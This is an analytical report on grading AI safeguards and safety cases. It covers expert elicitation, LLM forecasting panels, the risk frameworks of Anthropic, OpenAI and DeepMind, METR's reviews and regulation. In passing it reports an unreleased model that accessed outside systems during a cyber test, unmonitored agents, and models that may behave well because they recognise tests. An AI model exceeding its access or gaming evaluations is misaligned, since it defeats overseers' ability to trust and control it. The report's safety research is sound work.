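Graydon and Holloway propose three ways to test whether a method really measures confidence. A developer could adapt them to safeguards as follows:

| Test | What a good method should do | How to test it on a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Give similar results when different people apply it to the same argument | Have several teams grade one safety case separately |
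| Insensitivity to harmless variation | Give similar results for different but acceptable arguments about the same system | Have several teams write their own arguments from the same evidence, and grade them all |
| Predictive power | Give higher confidence to systems that later have fewer accidents | Compare the grades with later red-team results |

A method that always reported "medium confidence" would pass the tests of repeatability and harmless variation, so only a test of predictive power can show that a grade carries information. But a method that isn't repeatable can't predict well, because its result depends on who used it.

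None of the methods discussed so far has passed all three tests. GRADE has the best evidence of repeatability. Raters who had trained together agreed well, but experienced reviewers agreed much less. Several techniques in the NASA study fail the test of harmless variation, because their results change when somebody divides the hazards differently. Reviews, checklists and searches for defeaters haven't passed the tests either. In 2024, Diemert, Shortt and Weber were still calling for controlled experiments, including some on repeatability.

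Predictive power is the hardest property to test, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. Red-team results are more plentiful, but a test still needs many of them. Suppose red teams break 20% of the safeguards graded "high" and 50% of those graded "low". To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 40 safeguards with each grade.

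Few developers have that many, so they would have to pool their results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites a possible model, the confidential and voluntary system NASA has run since 1976 for reporting aviation incidents. People aren't punished for what they report, so they have less reason to hide failures.

### Eliciting judgements from experts

When data are missing, a structured procedure can reduce some known faults of expert judgement. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts receive the same briefing and separately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates, often over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful expert to sway the others.

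*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months and that some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. Clymer and colleagues' safety case forecasts risk only one month ahead, so a full Delphi study would finish after the forecast expired. Developers could use Delphi studies for quantities that change slowly, such as how long novices persist, and faster methods for the rest.

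In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change the risk from one kind of attack. The experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. According to a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert gave a best guess and a range by answering a sequence of questions meant to reduce overconfidence.

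The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1 while the number of attackers has no upper limit. They also disagreed more when they had to imagine a more capable AI system. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts see where they disagree.

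Delphi gives a well-calibrated expert no more influence than an overconfident one. Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, weights experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers only the organiser knows. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers across all the questions if the expert is well calibrated.

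For N questions, let sᵢ be the share of true answers that fell in interval i, and pᵢ the share that should have. The mismatch is

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. An expert with 1, 9, 9 and 1 of 20 true answers in the four intervals has no mismatch and scores 1. An overconfident expert with 4, 6, 6 and 4 has a mismatch of about 12.4 and scores 0.006. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, because otherwise experts could do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. Even if the overconfident expert's ranges were twice as informative as the first expert's, the overconfident expert would get only about 1% of the two experts' combined weight.

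The method depends on finding test questions that resemble the real one. In the running example, an organiser could ask how many hours it took previous red teams to find a bypass, or what share of planted cases another company's monitors caught, as long as the experts hadn't seen the results. General biology questions would test knowledge that may not help much in predicting how attackers get past a classifier.

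### Panels made of language models

Language models can answer such questions in minutes. Barrett and colleagues ran their panel of GPT-4o-mini copies, whose estimates for eight defeaters appeared earlier, as a Delphi study. They gave the copies roles such as economist or policy analyst and set the model to vary its answers. After each round, every copy received a summary of the panel's answers. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

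To combine the final answers, Barrett and colleagues gave more weight to copies whose estimates had changed less between rounds. Unlike Cooke's method, which gives more weight to accurate experts, this rewards consistency. A copy that ignored the evidence and said 70% in every round would get more weight than one that revised its estimate after learning from the discussion.

Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions that the forecasting site Metaculus had posted after the model's training data ended, and whose answers were already known. The panel was better calibrated on these questions than the site's human forecasters, and tended to give less extreme probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't show that the panel could tell likely events from unlikely ones, as grader A's record of 60% forecasts illustrates. The copies tended to disagree more on questions that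 the panel got wrong, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

Barrett and colleagues then ran the panel ten times on each of the eight defeaters. The standard deviation for each defeater was only 4 to 7 percentage points, which they count in the method's favour. But every run used the same model and the same roles, so an error in the model's knowledge would affect all ten runs.

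Suppose that the true probability of a defeater is 40%, and that the panel's answers average 68% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The typical error, combining the panel's bias with its random variation, is

√(28² + 5²/n)

percentage points for the average of n runs. That is 28.4 points for one run and 28.0 for ten. More runs make the answer more reproducible and leave it just as wrong. Nobody has an outcome against which to check the estimates for the defeaters, so the panel's real bias on them is unknown.

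Lorenz and Fritz tested newer models on quantities with known values. They took AI agents' success rates on three sets of cybersecurity tests, hid one rate at a time, and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the rest. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Using the average of the other agents' scores as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

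The panels judged their own uncertainty less well. Their members' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tests. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. Murray and colleagues also found that simulated experts expressed less uncertainty than human ones, especially about more capable AI systems, and predicted a lower total risk. A developer that replaced its human experts with simulated ones could therefore get a lower risk estimate and a narrower range without any new evidence.

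Most of the panels' skill came from knowing which agents they were judging. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tests, the estimates became useless on two of the three sets. On one set, the panels also made their largest errors about agents that outperformed all the others they had seen. Both results suggest caution about a model's grades for new safeguards, which have no reputation for the model to draw on and may face attacks unlike any before.

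Simulated panels can still help developers find and fix ambiguous questions before paying human experts. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated an earlier study of ransomware, their panels differed systematically from the human experts on one question. The models' written reasons showed that the question was ambiguous, and a clearer wording produced consistent estimates.

None of these studies asked people or models to forecast whether an AI safeguard would fail and then checked their forecasts. Lorenz and Fritz's design would suit such a test. Gray Swan's tracker has results for 54 models, so a researcher could hide one model's break rate, describe its safeguards, and ask human experts and simulated ones to estimate the rate. The hidden results would have to be newer than the forecasting model's training data, since the model could otherwise have memorised them.

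## How frontier developers and outside reviewers grade safeguards

Nobody has measured how well people forecast AI safeguard failures, but developers have to decide now whether to release their models. As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base that decision largely on written arguments, and they state most of their conclusions in words such as "low", "likely" and "sufficient".

### Anthropic's standard of a strong argument

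Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. A model reaches the policy's first threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The developer should then "make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing the model. Anthropic expects this to require a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably and sustainably get around the safeguards.

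The wording covers the attacker and the baseline, but Anthropic gives no figures for "strong", "significantly" or "reliably". Outside testers such as FAR.AI and Gray Swan publish attack costs and success rates, but Anthropic's table of thresholds uses neither as a pass mark. The standard also applies to the risk that a release adds, not the share of risk that safeguards remove. The safeguarded assistant in the earlier uplift example would probably fail, because its release made a successful attack much more likely even though the safeguards removed most of the harm.

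A higher threshold covers models that can replace the few hundred specialists able to develop new weapons of this kind. At this threshold, even a team with millions of dollars should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.

These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. At the first threshold, it commits to keeping its existing protections or better ones, including classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose. A developer can test this by sending the same attacks to the old and new classifiers. But if attackers have improved in the meantime, an equally robust classifier protects people less than the first ones did.

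Anthropic previously organised its policy around AI Safety Levels, which were sets of required protections. It now asks for arguments instead, because it can't say far in advance which tests or safeguards a future model will need. It acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

Some capability thresholds in the policy are more exact than anything in it about safeguards. For example, one threshold for automated AI research is met when the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of the automation. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing power and better algorithms, the threshold is roughly an 81-fold gain in a year.

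### The wording of Anthropic's risk grades

The policy requires regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages and covers three threats, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment is the most formal. It rests on eight main claims:

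| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities | unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | low |
| Severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown | very unlikely |
| Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | low |
| Safeguards mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | likely |
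| Safeguards mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | somewhat likely |
| Threat modelling | sufficient |
| Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | low |

Two of these claims are about mitigation, which Anthropic describes as "likely to be mitigated" or "somewhat likely to be mitigated". "Likely" could describe how effective the safeguards are, meaning that they stop most attempts to cause harm, or how confident Anthropic is that they stop nearly all of them. If "likely" means an independent 80% chance of stopping each attempt, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If it means that Anthropic is 80% sure the safeguards stop nearly everything, that chance is not much above 20%.

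Anthropic claims that harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated, and it divides this claim into four parts. Three of them, including those about reversible and irreversible harm from the company's own use of its models, are graded "likely". The part about harm from outside use is graded only "somewhat likely", but Anthropic considers such harm unlikely compared with harm from internal use. This resembles the earlier rule for partitioned subclaims, in which a weaker part matters less if it contains less of the concern.

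The claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four supporting claims, each with a weaker grade. Experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests each support a grade of "unlikely". Anthropic's experiments with training designed to go wrong, and its review of how it trained these particular models, each support "somewhat unlikely". Combining these grades into "very unlikely" is reasonable only if the four lines of evidence are fairly independent. Suppose "unlikely" means a 20% probability and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 0.5%, but if all four lines of evidence have the same blind spot, the probability stays at 20%. A model that behaves well because it recognises tests could distort several of these lines of evidence at once.

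Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. Greater uncertainty can justify a higher risk estimate. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if the safety argument is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. When confidence in the argument falls from 99.9% to 99%, the overall risk rises more than fivefold, from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 9,100. But a reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether the safeguards or the evidence got weaker. Medical reviewers who use GRADE would report the size of an effect separately from the certainty of the evidence for it.

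The same system card does separate them when it discusses biological weapons. Anthropic judges that the model is below its threshold for developing new weapons, and adds that it holds this view "with some uncertainty".

### Evidence about Anthropic's biological safeguards

Anthropic's evidence about misuse comes largely from searches for jailbreaks. Its February 2026 risk report covers the availability of highly effective universal jailbreaks and how the company deals with them. This kind of evidence supports a claim about recovery from jailbreaks better than a claim that nobody will ever get through. In September, the system card reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. How much that result counts depends on how likely the search was to find such a jailbreak if one existed.

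According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report weaknesses. It built an automated red-teaming system, compared its findings with those of bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on October 6. If Anthropic's own search finds no jailbreaks, that is now stronger evidence that the classifiers are robust than it used to be, at least against attackers like the bounty participants. The comparison doesn't cover more sophisticated attackers, though Anthropic set the goal because it may one day face them.

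Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would reach this goal by January 2027. Published goals with dates and stated confidence give graders forecasts they can score, which they otherwise lack, although one success isn't enough to judge whether "moderate" was the right level of confidence.

A search for jailbreaks also can't reveal that a classifier is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. For eleven months, until April 2026, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations. The February report appeared during that time. To see how much such a gap could matter, suppose a classifier misses 1 harmful request in 1,000 where it runs, and that 2% of harmful requests come through a channel where it doesn't. The overall miss rate is then

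0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%,

or about 21 times the figure from testing. Contractors may be less likely than the public to send such requests, so the actual effect could be much smaller. Still, "the classifier runs on all traffic" is a sideclaim of any argument that goes from test results to real use, and somebody has to check it separately. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists another disclosure of this kind, about unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

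### OpenAI's framework and its training guidelines

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until its safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical must meet the same standard during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

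According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders from different departments reads two reports. One covers what the model can do, and the other, the Safeguards Report, covers the design of the safeguards and how the company verified that they work. The group then assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

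Keeping the reports separate prevents a modest capability score from obscuring a weak safeguard. But the standard is pass or fail, so "sufficiently minimized" could describe a safeguard that strong evidence shows is just good enough, or one that looks excellent in a few tests. The framework leaves the advisory group to decide how to weigh the strength of the evidence against the remaining risk.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal cyber test, and the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

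The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of this kind. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts it can make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

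Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process in these guidelines:

- A colleague who didn't write the safety case writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders then review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.
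- Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.
- If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect immediately.

The dissent report resembles the counter-cases discussed earlier, and the pause makes a new defeater a reason to suspend the claim until somebody has answered it. With two independent risk assessments for each run, OpenAI could also measure how closely its graders agree, if it keeps the figures they gave before discussing them. But these are guidelines for training, and the company was still putting them into practice when it published them. They don't set a scale or a level of risk at which a reviewer should use the veto.

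In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised the company's safeguards by stage. OpenAI relies on sandboxes (closed computing environments) during research, on alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and on protections against misuse after release. A grade for one stage therefore doesn't apply to the others.

### Google DeepMind's safety cases

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* outlines version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. DeepMind defines Tracked and Critical Capability Levels for misuse, machine-learning R&D and misalignment. It assesses risk both before safeguards (inherent risk) and with them in place (residual risk). Safety cases and a governance review connect these assessments to the decision.

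The framework also defines its thresholds in words rather than numbers. In the 2025 version, a model reached the critical level for biological and similar weapons if it gave people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale.

Comparing inherent with residual risk is the most direct way that any of the three companies expresses effectiveness, because the difference between the two is what the safeguards contribute. The comparison alone doesn't express confidence. In the DeepMind case that six outsiders reviewed, the company never stated how much confidence the decision required. According to the audit framework, "a route is not the same as a completed public proof", and a reader who knows only the route can't tell how demanding DeepMind's reviewers are.

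### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026 it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, for which, as METR (2026) explains, Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy. The three reviews that followed had very different access:

| Published | Subject | What METR could see | View of Anthropic's risk grade | Main reservation |
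|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated R&D, February report | Additional internal documents and answers to questions | Agreed with "very low" | The report's evidence was inadequate |
| October | Misalignment, August report | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Affirmed that risk is low | Methodology |
| November | Automated R&D, August report | A private version and extensive internal data | Agreed with "low" | Models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

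METR agreed with the grade every time and had reservations about how Anthropic reached it or what else followed. The May review shows how this can happen. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) grades each major claim in three ways. Adequacy of information is about whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly. Analytical rigour is about whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether Anthropic is calibrated about how strong the evidence is. Agreement is about whether METR considers the claim strongly supported, using any source. These are four of the five claims it graded:

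| Claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | significant issues | sufficient | agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated R&D low for now | significant issues | not applicable | uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | significant issues | sufficient | agree |
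| The same would be true if all developers had similar models and practices | sufficient | not applicable | agree |

METR thus accepted Anthropic's conclusion but doubted the inference behind it, which makes its objections undercutting defeaters. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR (2026) writes that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report alone.

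METR's scale for the severity of issues is easy to misread because two equally weak arguments can get different grades for rigour, depending on what else METR knows. METR calls an issue "critical" if it is serious enough to make METR disagree with the report's key conclusion, and "significant" if it creates real uncertainty without going that far. METR called no issue critical because outside evidence supported the conclusion. It says that without that evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the same issues critical.

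Most of the objections were about the report's main evidence, a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 employees chose it and were right, the chance could have been 40%, much too high to rule the ability out. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

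Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One participant had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50%. METR found no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up on only one kind of answer can distort a result even without pressure. If some employees answered too high because they misread the question, others may have answered too low for the same reason, and Anthropic didn't follow up with them.

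METR also objected that AI could be dangerous before it fully automated research. If AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. The current scaling policy covers dramatic acceleration as well as full automation.

After sending its review to Anthropic, METR wrote a second version based on corrections it expected Anthropic to make. In that version, METR dropped its objection about the miscounted employee, which changed its overall assessment of the information from "significant issue" to no issues, but it still had doubts about the argument.

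### How much a reader can check

Anthropic could have vetoed the May review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under similar terms in October and also report no redactions. They call their review "relatively lightweight" because they had only the internal report to work from. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the review questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in an argument, but they can't discover that a developer left out an unfavourable test.

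METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on a much deeper investigation, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind it. It concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low but that the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. In the companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another assessor might have disagreed.

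These reviews don't include an outside grade for Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. METR said in May that it hadn't reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons and lacked the relevant expertise.

### Principles for evaluators and levels for audits

The UK AI Security Institute's principles for safeguards against misuse describe five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and argues that the evidence and the plan are enough. These steps organise the developer's argument but don't provide a scale for grading the result. Two developers could follow every step and still mean different things by "sufficient", but a reviewer could see where they differed because both would have written down their requirements and assumptions.

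In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues grade the audit instead, defining four AI Assurance Levels. A level 1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. At level 4, auditors verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

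An assurance level describes only how much confidence a review's findings deserve. A thorough audit that finds a classifier poor could therefore have a higher assurance level than a brief audit that suggests an excellent classifier works. Reporting the level next to a separate grade for effectiveness would show readers how much confidence to place in the findings, which the word "reviewed" doesn't. For example, METR's October and November reviews both count as outside reviews, although one team read a single document and the other had extensive internal data.

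### The York critique

The safety case is a method from older industries, and AI developers who write safety cases borrow its name and some of its authority. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York argue that these developers have borrowed too little of the method itself. They use the term "alignment safety cases" for the approach that AI safety researchers and frontier developers have adopted.

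Feakins and colleagues object mainly to when alignment safety cases are made. In established practice, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. The safety case records which hazards they identified and how they changed the design in response. Alignment safety cases are mostly arguments that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests didn't reveal anything bad enough to rule out deployment. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development. Test flights without crashes are only one part of the argument that an aircraft is safe.

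They also find faults in individual arguments. In one published example, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute offer evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument that connects the two. Bloomfield and Rushby warn about this missing step from a measurement to a useful claim. Another proposal splits the safety case into separate parts, such as one for pretraining. Feakins and colleagues think this hides how decisions at one stage affect the next. They worry that the result will be "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

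If the critique is right that most of the evidence comes from tests of the finished system, then the limits on testing described earlier fully apply to grades based on that evidence. Evidence from the system's design could help. For example, a developer might show that it removed dangerous material from the training data, so that an attacker who gets past the classifier finds less to extract.

It's less clear how much design evidence can show. Engineers can explain why a turbine blade survives a bird strike, but they can't yet explain in similar detail why a model refuses a request. Feakins and colleagues make a stronger case about organisational decisions, such as who can switch off a classifier and who checks that it is on. An argument covering a system's whole life might have caught hazards such as the contractor chats.

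Feakins and colleagues also say that the usual argument for AI safety cases, that they have worked in other industries, fails if developers don't adopt the techniques that made them work. This is a fair point, but adopting those techniques wouldn't prove much either, because there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in the industries that developed them.

One of their criticisms seems too strong. They object to reviewing a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case, because industry authorities considered and rejected risk cases, and because risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. That history doesn't show that looking for contrary arguments is useless. Practitioners report finding real faults this way, and OpenAI's dissent report applies the same idea. OpenAI's guidelines also at least partly address the objection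 about timing by calling for the argument before and during training.

### Testing the decision-maker

A grade is useful only if the person who acts on it understands it. In their August 2026 paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues argue that a good safety case used to be evidence of understanding, because people had to understand a system to write one. Developers now work under more time pressure and can have AI write the documents, so a company may have a coherent safety case that nobody there really understands.

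They propose that the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small assurance case with the top claim "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". It covers four things:

- the argument that the system is safe
- the system and its surroundings
- the decision itself
- the way somebody framed the decision, and why

For each of these, the decision-maker must show that they can explain it, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, which makes 20 combinations to test. The decision-maker also lists what they don't understand and whether it matters, and records any unease, which may point to a doubt nobody has put into words.

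In the running example, a tester could ask an executive what "66% confidence" would become if the recovery plan were useless. An executive who confused the cumulative rule with the diversity rule would expect the other two subclaims to make up for the plan's failure. The tester could also ask whether "low risk" means that the safeguard is strong or that attacks are rare.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the uncertainty is much greater. They report that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They tested their own method by playing the roles themselves, and they did not give anyone the tests they devised for decision-makers. Nobody yet knows whether executives who pass would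 make better decisions, or whether they could pass by rehearsing the answers. They also report a practical obstacle: developers don't currently provide safety cases for their frontier models, though companies that build products on those models would benefit from them.

### What the law requires

Some developers keep their legal compliance documents separate from their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, and Anthropic has a similar compliance framework. The laws require developers to explain what they do about safeguards, and leave the choice of method largely to them:

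| Rule | What a developer must explain about safeguards | Required grade |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, with what safety margin, and what would invalidate the justification | An estimate of the risk, in numbers or words; none for the safeguard |
| California's SB 53 | How it applies safeguards, reviews whether they are adequate, and uses outsiders to assess whether they work | None |
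| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | None |

The EU Code, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, requires the most detail. Signatories have to test whether their safeguards work as planned, including against jailbreaks, and consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. They also estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They can express this as a probability distribution, but they may instead use a risk matrix or a word such as "moderate", despite the faults that Cox and Budescu documented in those formats.

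California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to make it more like California's law.

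SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives a published grade some legal weight, but it also gives developers a reason to be vague. A regulator could test the claim that a classifier misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks of a stated kind, but would find it very hard to prove that "likely to be mitigated" was false.
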